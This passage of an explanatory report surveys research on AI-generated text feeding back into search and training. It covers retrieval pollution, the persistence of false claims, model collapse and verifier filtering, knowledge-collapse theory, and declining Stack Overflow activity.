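Models can now produce such copies in large numbers. Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when models' answers are added to the collection the models search. The researchers started with human-written documents, added answers that five models had written from memory, and then had the models search the enlarged collection and add new answers, for ten rounds in all.

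At first, the added text improved search. On one set of trivia questions, the share with a correct answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. Over later rounds, this share fell by about a fifth on two other sets of questions, and generated text consistently ranked above human-written pages. The models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

One possible reason is that the generated documents mostly repeated what the models would have answered anyway. If so, search would do little harm on questions the models already got right, but would be less likely to turn up a page that could correct their mistakes. According to Liu's *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a sequel called *Breaking the Spiral* links the build-up of false documents to persistent failures on particular questions and proposes a way to make search results more balanced.

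Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then had a cheap model write 20 more pages per question by combining the originals. Once generated pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

The generated pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), so checking their accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But the 20 new pages added no evidence, since they were generated from the same ten originals. If the originals shared a mistake, the new pages could make it look better supported.

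In a second test, the added pages contained plausible but false details. These pages took up about 19% of the top ten results when BM25 ranked them, but a language model doing the ranking excluded nearly all of them. In both cases, the model writing the answers rarely cited the false pages, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%. Yu and colleagues warn that ranking with a language model is often too expensive for large search systems.

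A model may also favour articles based on its own answers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, and got ten different answers. They then turned one answer into an article, replaced one of the original sources with it, and repeated the process. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. When they ran the simulation again from the start, the answers settled on different streamers, so the agreement was partly due to chance.

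Of 1,528 such simulations with several models, 80% ended with answers that were essentially the same every time. The models cited articles based on their own answers more often than other sources, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. The researchers left out questions with a single correct answer, so these results concern the variety of the answers, not their accuracy. They also didn't simulate people publishing anything new.

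AI-generated pages are already common among the sources chatbots use. For the questions in this study, an AI detector classified 39% of ChatGPT's sources as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 43% in June. Most of the questions were about comparing products, businesses and the like, so the share may be lower for medical or scientific subjects.

### How a false claim survives cautious writing

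A page can pass on a falsehood without endorsing it. Liu tested this with 12 facts, each paired with a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston. For each fact, the same model played two writers, who each wrote one short article per round for five rounds, using 12 items of source material. Six items gave the false version and two gave the true one.

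From the third round on, Liu used the previous round's articles as two of the remaining items in one condition and outside material in the other. The table shows how many of the 24 final articles for each model in each condition contained the complete false claim and how many endorsed it.

| Model | False claim, outside material | False claim, returning articles | Endorsed, outside material | Endorsed, returning articles |
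|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM | 22 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen | 22 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi | 17 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| All four | 85 | 92 | 22 | 14 |

When articles were used as sources for later ones, the share containing the complete false claim rose by 7.3 percentage points, while the share endorsing it fell by 8.3 points. Both can happen because a writer who finds conflicting accounts may report the disagreement. One article said that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, while others placed it in Washington. It endorsed neither city, but it still contained the full false claim, which a later writer could repeat.

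The fall in endorsement could be due to chance, since its uncertainty range runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3. The range for the rise in false claims is 2.1 to 13.5 points, which excludes zero, but six of the seven additional articles containing the false claim came from Kimi. The other models had little room for an increase because nearly all their articles already contained it.

In a follow-up experiment, Liu removed the false detail from some earlier articles and left the rest of the text almost unchanged. For instance, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". This made almost no difference. In the first run, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 did when it was removed. In the second run, both figures were 36. The outside material still contained the detail, and one model put the briefing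 back in Houston. Removing a false claim from one page may therefore do little while other pages still carry it.

The main limitation is that three-quarters of the outside accounts were false by design, so the study can't show how often falsehoods would survive if most sources were accurate. Even when no articles were returned, 89% of the final articles contained the false claim. Survival also varied by claim. No final article repeated the claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president (he was the 42nd) without rejecting it, probably because the models had learned the right number in training. But every final article on the domestication of horses repeated a date 4,000 years too early without rejecting it.

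### After someone publishes a correction

Fact-checkers can publish a reliable page on a topic that had none. Since February 2026, Full Fact has been testing whether ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models use such pages. Its reporters ask the models a neutral question just before publishing a fact check, then ask it again afterwards.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 from before the fact checks came out and six from afterwards. Some entries cover several models. Three models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three corrected this after the fact check appeared. Grok also stopped describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, but two Gemini models continued to. Grok withdrew a false claim about something Zohran Mamdani had said, but then wrongly stated that he was not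 mayor of New York.

These tests don't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total. Both companies that replied to Full Fact questioned the method. OpenAI said the tests used a programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and gave the model links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it tried the same claims on its website, the answers consistently debunked them.

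### Which sources bring in ground truth

Retrieval can tie a model's answer to the facts only if someone has observed the relevant fact and the system finds a page that reports the observation accurately. To judge whether a page is accurate, it helps to know where the claim came from, whether other pages support it independently, how old the evidence is and how directly the page draws on it.

Attributing a claim to a well-known publication doesn't establish that it came from there. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported this, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. ChatGPT did better on a claim about a petition in Taiwan, noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese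 state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

A system would need information about which pages derive from which to judge whether they are independent. Liu suggests recording these relationships so that search systems can avoid giving too much weight to many rewrites of one account. This would be difficult on the open web, where articles often leave out their sources, but even a partial record could help identify obvious copies.

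Old evidence can mislead even when it was once correct. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A page's date can also mislead. An article about knuckles published this morning may rest entirely on the 1990 study of swollen hands, which is 21 years older than the X-ray study from 2011.

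Even when good evidence exists, a system may not be able to reach it. Every question in the Stanford test came from BBC reporting, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in only 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers think this largely reflects the BBC's restrictions on AI companies and how far each company complies with them. A system that can't open the original report may have to rely on someone else's summary of it.

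For the knuckle question, a careful system would count ten blog posts about the 1990 study as one source and give more weight to the X-ray study, which looked for arthritis directly. If nobody had taken the X-rays, even a perfect search could have found only what people believed.

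## What stops models from degrading when they retrain on generated text?

Generated text can end up in the next model's training data. Developers collect some of it from the web by accident and generate some on purpose because they need more text than people have written. Repeated training on generated data can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety. Developers can prevent collapse by keeping old data, filtering the generated data or adding fresh data, but preventing collapse doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

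### Replacing old data or keeping it

Suppose 100 people weigh a parcel, each with a typical error of 1 kg, and a model learns the average. The average has a variance of 1/100, or 0.01, so its typical error is 100 grams. The model then generates 100 made-up weighings, scattered around its average as widely as the real ones were around the truth. A second model learns only from these and generates 100 more for a third, and so on. Each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds a new random slip. With n samples per round, the average that model number t learns has a variance of

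t/n

For the tenth model this is 0.10, a typical error of 316 grams.

Now suppose every model learns from all the data so far, both real and generated. In round t, the newest samples are only one part in t of the total, so their slip moves the average only 1/t as far. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth model has a variance of 0.015, which corresponds to a typical error of 124 grams. No later model's typical error exceeds 128 grams, no matter how small a share of the data the real weighings become. Dey and Donoho (2024) prove in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same two patterns hold for a wide family of statistical models when samples are large.

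Replacing the data also destroys variety. If a fact appears in one text per round on average, each round's sample has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and later models then cannot learn it. Common beliefs can disappear too, but more slowly. Suppose 60% of a model's answers say that cracking your knuckles is harmless, and each new model learns from 100 of its predecessor's answers. Random drift makes all the answers the same after about 135 rounds on average, with a 40% chance that they are all wrong.

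### Where the dispute stands

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each one trains on its predecessor's output, an effect they named "model collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that error stays bounded if developers keep the old data. Later work has supported both results, but researchers still disagree about how serious the risk is when real and generated data are mixed. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some theories predict stability if the share of real data stays high enough, while another predicts collapse even in mixtures.

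Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, collapse means only error that grows without limit. Keeping the data prevents this, but the error can still end up 28% larger than with the real data alone (128 grams instead of 100).

It is also unclear which case resembles real training. Old pages often stay on the web, but a developer may train on only a sample of them. Dey and Donoho simulated models that each learned from a random sample of all the data so far. The error seemed to level off at a higher value than when each model used all the data, but the researchers could not tell whether it was still rising slowly.

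Generating more data each round can also keep the error bounded, as Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. If the parcel models discarded old data but doubled the number of samples every round, the variance would never exceed 2/n. But the extra samples only preserve the first model's estimate more accurately, so they can't correct it.

### Filtering with a verifier

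A verifier can add knowledge that the generated data lacks. It is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects each output before anyone trains on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model that first learned from real data repeatedly generates new examples and retrains only on those the verifier accepts.

In their theory, each example consists of a question, described by a list of numbers x, and a generated answer y. The verifier accepts the example if

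|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here θ_c is the verifier's best estimate of how answers depend on questions, so x·θ_c is its predicted answer. The margin on the right allows for the verifier's uncertainty (r) and for random noise (σ_c). The model receives only a pass or fail result for each example.

For the parcel, this means accepting every weight within a fixed distance of the one the verifier believes. After one round, the model's squared error is approximately

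m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁

where n₀ is the number of real weighings and n₁ the number of accepted generated ones. The filter reduces variance, because m₂, the fraction of the generated weights' variance that survives it, is always below 1. But if the verifier's belief is wrong, the filter also shifts the average by m₁, which adds bias. (The remaining term, m₃, measures how lopsided the accepted weights are, and matters little here.) Filtering improves the model if it removes more variance than the bias adds.

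The table applies this theory to a parcel that weighs 10 kg. Each round, the model generates so many estimates of the parcel's weight that sampling noise is negligible, and the verifier accepts those within 2 kg of its own belief.

| Round | Typical error if the verifier believes 10.00 kg | 10.15 kg | 10.30 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 g | 100 g | 100 g |
| 1 | 77 g | 84 g | 103 g |
| 3 | 46 g | 93 g | 169 g |
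| 10 | 8 g | 139 g | 277 g |
| Long run | 0 g | 150 g | 300 g |

The middle verifier is the most realistic and the most misleading. A developer who stopped after one round would conclude that filtering works, but by the tenth round the model would be worse than it was at the start.

Yi and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model ends up at what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", which in this example is the verifier's own estimate of the weight. Each round multiplies the model's distance from this point by a factor below 1. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up, so the verifier in the table fully determines the final answer even though it rejects only about one weight in twenty.

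The verifier's belief has this much influence partly because the loop discards the real weighings after the first round. If each retraining instead gave them half the weight, the same equations imply that the final estimate would depend 82% on the weighings and 18% on the verifier's belief.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator that had learned from only 500 real images of handwritten digits. The verifier was a program trained to tell real images from generated ones. For each digit, the generator retrained on the 10% of its images that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator that learned from all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

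The strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 images, so it provided information that the generator had never had. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and with some of them the generator stalled early or declined. A second measure, how well the generator accounted for unseen real digits, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even as the generated images continued to look sharper.

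In the text test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each of 15 rounds, it retrained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose at first and then levelled off, while a version without filtering stayed close to its starting score. Both the filter and the final test measured shared words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries became more truthful.

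Even a verifier with access to the truth can filter too strictly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves that tightening the filter can increase a model's error when training adjusts only part of the model, as developers often do to save computing power. A strict filter leaves fewer examples, and most of them may be ones the model already handled well. Some randomness in the generated answers can also help, since a model can't learn from a correct answer it never generates.

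### What a filter does to beliefs

Developers already use models to choose training text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected by a program trained on a Llama model's ratings of how educational pages were. Training on this collection raised scores by 12% on a test of general knowledge and 24% on a test of science questions. Such a filter carries over the Llama model's knowledge and possibly its misconceptions. It might well rate a clearly written page as educational even if the page wrongly says that knuckle cracking wears out the joints.

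Even a slight preference for a false belief can make it dominant if the filter runs repeatedly. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer about knuckles only 10% of the time, but 60% of reviewers believe the myth, and each reviewer approves only answers they agree with. Wrong answers are then 1.5 times as likely to be approved as right ones. If each new model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the odds of a wrong answer grow by half every round. The model is wrong 46% of the time by the fifth round and 86% by the tenth. If 60% of the reviewers rejected the myth instead, the same process would nearly eliminate it.

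The same reviewers may know more than the model about most other subjects, so the model's average accuracy could rise while it became less accurate about knuckles. A strict verifier such as a proof checker avoids this problem because its decisions don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### When human curation backfires

Human curation, in which people choose the outputs they prefer for the next round of training, usually brings a single model closer to those people's preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that curation can move a model further from those preferences when models train on each other's outputs.

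The researchers tested this with two image generators. They simulated each model's curators with a formula that favoured warm colours for the first model and cool colours for the second. At first, half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. The researchers then added curated images to the first model's data, raising their share to 60%. This made its images warmer when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In one setting where more than 30% did, the extra curation made its images less warm, because many of the added images reflected the other curators' preference for cool colours.

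Curation can also backfire even when it pushes a model in a good direction. For example, it might make a model's answers one point more accurate but one point less detailed. If the second model learns from these answers and the first then learns from the second, the loss of detail could eventually lower the first model's accuracy by 1.5 points, for a net loss of half a point. Zhang and colleagues give an example with these numbers, about captions and images. The feedback in their example is so strong that repeated training would move the models away from this result, but weaker feedback can produce the same reversal when repeated training does settle.

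The experiment measured colour preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about factual beliefs. But a medical chatbot reviewed by doctors could have a similar problem if much of its training text came from chatbots whose reviewers preferred reassuring folklore.

### How much fresh data is enough?

Fresh data can stop errors from accumulating without a verifier. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analysed models that each learn from n new real observations and from samples generated by the previous model, with no access to older real data. If w is the weight on the new observations and k is the number of real samples per generated one, the variance of a learned average settles at

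(1/n) × [w² + k(1 − w)²] / (2w − w²)

This is finite for any weight above zero, but it can be very large. The table shows the result for 100 new weighings and 100 generated ones per round.

| Weight on the new weighings | Typical error in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 g |
| 61.8% | 79 g |
| 10% | 208 g |
| 1% | 702 g |

The best weight for the new weighings is 61.8%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Generated data helps because it carries some information from earlier weighings, which the new model doesn't have. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, adding generated data improves on the new weighings alone as long as the new weighings get more than a third of the weight. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) found the same best weight for certain models with more adjustable numbers than training examples. For a related method,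 real data should get at least half the weight.

These weights are hard to apply to web text because developers often can't tell which pages a model wrote. As He and colleagues show, simply pooling everything always gives a worse result than using the best weight.

Experiments also suggest that a little fresh data isn't enough to preserve quality. In a small simulation from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated data drifted further from the real data each round when 10% of the training samples were fresh, but stayed stable when 90% were. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10–20% of the data was generated, but did worse as that share rose towards 50%.

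*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work greatly underestimated how much human data is needed to keep models stable when they choose among a fixed set of possible outputs. The paper's condition for stability requires more human data as the number of outputs grows and as the rarest one becomes rarer. For ten equally common outputs at a temperature of 1, it requires more than 200 human examples per generated one. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but models with less human data may also remain stable.

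### Stable but wrong

A model can remain stable without using most of the information in people's observations. In the parcel example with fresh data, the typical error never falls below 79 grams, even after thousands of weighings. If developers kept every real weighing, the error would fall to 32 grams in ten rounds. Keeping only the first 100 weighings and adding generated ones also prevents runaway error, but as He and colleagues point out, generated data can't contain more information than the real data it came from.

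All these calculations assume that the real data are right on average. New human text often isn't, and text that merely repeats folklore adds no new observations, however recently someone wrote it. Suppose 55% of what people write about knuckles is wrong, and each new model learns from equal amounts of human text and its predecessor's answers, then answers at a temperature of 0.5. In Marchi and colleagues' equations, the share of wrong answers in the combined training text settles at about 69%. The model doesn't collapse, but it learns to give the wrong answer more often than people do, even though people still supply half of its data.

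## Will people go on producing new knowledge for models to learn from?

Fresh data can stop errors from building up over generations of models, but somebody has to collect it. A person who gets a good answer from a model has less reason to investigate for herself, and then nobody else benefits from what she would have found out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, worked out when this could wear away the knowledge that a whole community shares. (Acemoglu also co-wrote the theory of aggregators, which took people's observations as given.)

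### How good advice can erode shared knowledge

Take a programmer whose payment page keeps crashing. To fix it, she needs general knowledge, such as how the latest version of her database works, and personal knowledge, such as what is unusual about her own code. In the theory, personal knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Each round has four steps:

1. The programmer inherits the community's general knowledge and decides how much effort to put in.
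2. Her effort teaches her about her own code. As a by-product, it reveals a little about the database, which the community adds to its stock.
3. An AI system gives her advice about her own code, and she acts on everything she knows.
4. The database changes, so some of the general knowledge goes out of date.

Two equations describe what people know:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + k × e) + d

Y = y₀ + b × e + a

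X is the precision of general knowledge, which is one divided by the variance of its error. e is the effort each person makes, k is the amount of public knowledge that a unit of effort yields across everyone who pools what they learn, and d is how much the world changes between rounds. Y is the precision of the programmer's personal knowledge, which comes from what she would know anyway (y₀), her own effort (b × e) and the AI's advice (a).

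Advice and effort both add to Y, so better advice makes effort less worthwhile. The programmer ignores how her effort affects X, because her contribution is tiny and mostly helps other people. When advice improves, everyone sensibly puts in less effort, and the public stock shrinks.

If d is zero, old findings stay true, so the stock of knowledge can't shrink. The danger therefore applies to subjects that keep changing, such as software or new diseases, and much less to questions whose answers stay the same, such as whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

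### When the stock collapses

How far the stock of knowledge shrinks depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can collapse to nothing if the elasticity is above 4.

The number 4 comes from how effort changes when the stock is already very small. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because change does less damage to knowledge that is already imprecise. But people also make less effort, since personal knowledge is worth less when there is little general knowledge to combine it with. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls only to a half, which is more than the stock needs to recover, while with an elasticity of 6 it falls to an eighth, which is too little to stop the stock shrinking.

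When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the advice is. Below a certain accuracy, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above that accuracy, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces the stock of general knowledge, but never to zero.

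### Why less accurate advice can leave people better off

People can end up worse off even without a collapse. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and a task succeeds only if people get both the general part and the personal part right. The table shows what the equations imply in the long run (with y₀ = 0.5, b = 1, k = 10 and d = 0.1).

| Chance of getting the personal part right without effort | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance of getting the general part right | Success rate |
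|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 100% | 96% | 60% |
| 89% | 21% | 86% | 76% |
| 97% | 5% | 71% | 68% |
| 98.9% | 1% | 55% | 54% |
| 99.6% | 0.3% | 40% | 40% |

Without AI, effort raises the chance of getting the personal part right from 52% to 63%, and 63% of 96% is about 60%. The success rate peaks when people who make no effort get the personal part right about 90% of the time. Beyond that, the personal part can improve only a little, while the loss of general knowledge keeps growing.

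Nobody would notice this at first. If the most accurate advice in the table arrived in a community that had never had AI, the success rate would rise from 60% to 95%, because people would still have their old stock of general knowledge. After ten rounds the rate would be down to 64%, and it would keep falling toward 40%.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit the accuracy of personal advice from AI. If the stock of knowledge has already run low, a temporary ban on such advice would come first. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a limit on all companies would need international agreement.

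Pooling what people learn is a more attractive remedy. It raises k, which adds to general knowledge and makes effort more worthwhile. If ten times as many people pooled their findings in the example, the success rate with 97% accuracy would be 91% instead of 68%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always helps as long as the community hasn't already collapsed. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of pooling. But the best level of accuracy for advice rises only with the logarithm of the community's size, so even a huge increase in pooling raises it only slightly.

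### When AI adds to the stock

In the basic theory, AI gives personal advice and discovers nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that adds a fixed amount, s, to general knowledge in each round, so that k × e in the first equation becomes k × e + s. The stock of general knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

That last result depends on treating s as unrelated to the quality of the advice. An AI system that gives better advice may also discover more, as the mathematical proofs that AI now produces suggest. If its extra discoveries outweigh those that people no longer make, the stock grows. Kallel and El Louadi make this point with AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They say the theory's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to the stock. The extension meets their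 objection only in part, because it doesn't allow for discovery and advice improving together.

### Which assumptions the critics attack

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Doctors and engineers keep learning even when a machine answers well, because licensing, liability, reputation and curiosity give them reasons to. This makes a complete collapse less likely in those professions. But the theory's weaker result, that better advice reduces the stock of knowledge, holds at any elasticity.

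They also object that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and publish what they find. The theory has only one kind of effort, so it can't represent this. AI could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of work would add more to public knowledge. Both effects are plausible, but the workplace studies that Kallel and El Louadi cite measured productivity, not contributions to public knowledge.

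In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins disputes the assumption that everyone is alike. In evolutionary anthropology, grandmothers matter because they help younger relatives after their own childbearing years. Robbins argues that experienced people similarly pass on knowledge for the sake of apprentices or their profession, so good advice from a machine doesn't remove their motive. Mathematically, they have the same effect as s, because they add to the stock in every round, however little effort beginners make. The stock then can't collapse to zero, but it could still settle at a low level. Experienced people also need someone to teach, and beginners may ask a model instead.

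Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the theory is too optimistic. He argues that markets reward companies for private predictions about individuals but reward almost nobody for checking claims or reasoning in public. In the theory's terms, pooling may get worse when communities need it most. Fetzer favours public institutions that reward verification. He offers no data, but his argument identifies a real gap, because pooling in the theory either stays fixed or improves with AI.

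None of these replies addresses the theory's assumption that the AI's advice stays equally accurate even after human knowledge has disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi expect the advice to get worse too, because AI systems draw on what people know. By the theory's logic, worse advice would give people a reason to investigate again, which might halt the decline. But they would have less general knowledge to build on by then, so it isn't clear how far they would recover.

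### What a fall in human writing could mean

Suppose a database update makes some payment pages crash, and programmers write 100 posts about it. In ten posts, they report crashes they have seen. In another ten, they test a proposed fix and find that it fails on older phones. The other 80 repeat what is in those 20. A year later, programmers write only 20 posts about a similar bug.

If the 80 missing posts only repeat other posts, the next model loses little. It may even be more accurate, because 80 copies of an early mistake could have outweighed the results from people who tested the fix. Some repetition is useful, though, since a model can miss a fact that appears only once. If the missing posts include the ten crash reports, the model has fewer observations and may never learn that the bug exists. If they include the ten tests, it has fewer independent checks and may recommend a fix that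 doesn't work.

Counting posts doesn't distinguish between these cases, which is the main difficulty with the evidence from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer questions.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
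|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the counts show.

AI can't explain all of the fall, because the number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. KIberblick reports that many programmers blame the site's habit of quickly closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. A growing archive also leaves fewer basic questions to ask. But the fall sped up sharply after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi cite research which found that questions fell by about a quarter in the first six months, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted.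 This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early drop. The later drop fits the same explanation, since the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Programmers still run into bugs, so they probably still make many of the same observations, but in private chats. The clearest loss is in independent checks. If an AI company trains on those chats, a solution could reach later models without other programmers having had a chance to object. On Stack Overflow, as KIberblick points out, a reader could see the comments, the disagreements and the warning that a fix had stopped working in version 3.

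A University of Auckland study supports this concern. It followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were disproportionately likely to leave, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). These contributors most resemble Robbins's grandmothers, and their departure shows that experienced people don't always keep contributing in public. It doesn't refute her argument, since they may be teaching colleagues elsewhere.

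In response to predictions of Stack Overflow's demise, its head of community said that people have changed how they get knowledge, but that the knowledge hasn't disappeared (reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026)). The archived knowledge is still available for models to learn from, but programmers have written few public answers about software released this year. Models might make up for the shortage by reading manuals and code, or by running the code, but whether manuals and code are enough is an open question, according to KIberblick.

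There is less evidence about Wikipedia. A 2025 study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that people were reading and writing fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Wikipedia doesn't accept original research, so losing its editors would mean fewer people checking and summarizing sources, not fewer new observations.

### What mathematicians expect to gain from research

Unlike the programmer in the theory, academic mathematicians mainly produce public knowledge, and they build their careers on the proofs they publish. AI can weaken their incentive to produce proofs by solving a problem first, even if nobody asks it for personal advice.

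Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) adds that 9% of respondents had become more likely to stay, 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent academic post.

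Some respondents had already changed how they worked. One had decided against at least two projects because they feared AI would solve the problems first. Others had become reluctant to share unfinished work, and one said it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. This secrecy reduces what the theory calls pooling, so the public stock of knowledge could be smaller even if everyone worked as hard as before.

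These answers are evidence about incentives, but they don't show that knowledge has been lost. Brandenberger and coauthors distributed the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. People who said they were less likely to stay may also not leave. Almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. Those solutions added to mathematical knowledge, though they may also have discouraged the people who were working on the problems.

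Not everyone works for credit, and one respondent was relaxed about AI taking over part of the job: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." This supports the objection that people learn for reasons other than immediate use. But a mathematician who is content to read an AI's answer may not produce anything new, so curiosity does more to preserve people's understanding than to keep new discoveries coming.

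Understanding still matters when AI makes the discoveries. One respondent's project stalled for weeks because a relevant AI-generated paper was too unclear to follow and none of its human authors could explain it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians will increasingly interpret and communicate AI-generated results. They want universities to hire people based on talks, discussions, mentoring and joint work as well as papers. That would reward mathematicians for understanding results, including results that AI proved first.

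## Is error corrected more reliably in subjects where answers can be checked?

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several results that contradicted what most experts in the field believed. They could do this because mathematics is the clearest case of a checkable subject, one in which a test that doesn't rest on opinion can expose a wrong answer at reasonable cost. Other subjects fit this description less well. Five properties of the available check make most of the difference:

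- **Cost.** X-raying the hands of 215 people takes far more money and work than running a program.
- **Delay.** Donald Unger cracked his knuckles for decades before his X-rays could show anything.
- **Noise.** A check can give the wrong verdict by chance. Some people who never crack their knuckles get arthritis anyway.
- **Coverage.** A check may answer only part of the real question. The 1990 study measured swelling and grip, but people want to know about arthritis.
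- **Resistance to gaming.** Some checks are easy to pass with a wrong answer. A company that sells finger splints could run ten small studies and publish the one that found harm.

The table places eight subjects on these scales.

| Subject | Usual check | Cost | Delay | Noise | Coverage | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Proof checker | Low once someone has formalized the proof | Minutes to hours | Almost none | Full, if the formal statement is right | High |
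| Software | Automated tests | Low | Seconds to hours | Low | Partial | Medium |
| Laboratory science | Repeated experiments | Medium to high | Days to years | Medium | Partial | Medium |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Low | Days to years | High for a single forecast | Full, for the question as worded | High |
| Medicine | Randomized trial | Very high | Months to decades | Medium | Partial | Medium |
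| History | Newly found evidence | Varies | Unpredictable | High | Good for dates, poor for causes | Medium |
| Policy | Comparison of places with and without the policy | High | Years | High | Poor on whether the policy is good | Low |
| Ethics | None that is decisive | – | – | – | – | – |

These placements are rough, and individual questions can be much easier or harder to check than is typical for their subject. For example, the date of a treaty is easier to check than the effect of a new drug after thirty years.

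When a check is quick and precise, it is easy to overlook what it doesn't measure. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. Heart recordings confirmed that the heartbeats became more regular. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, the patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

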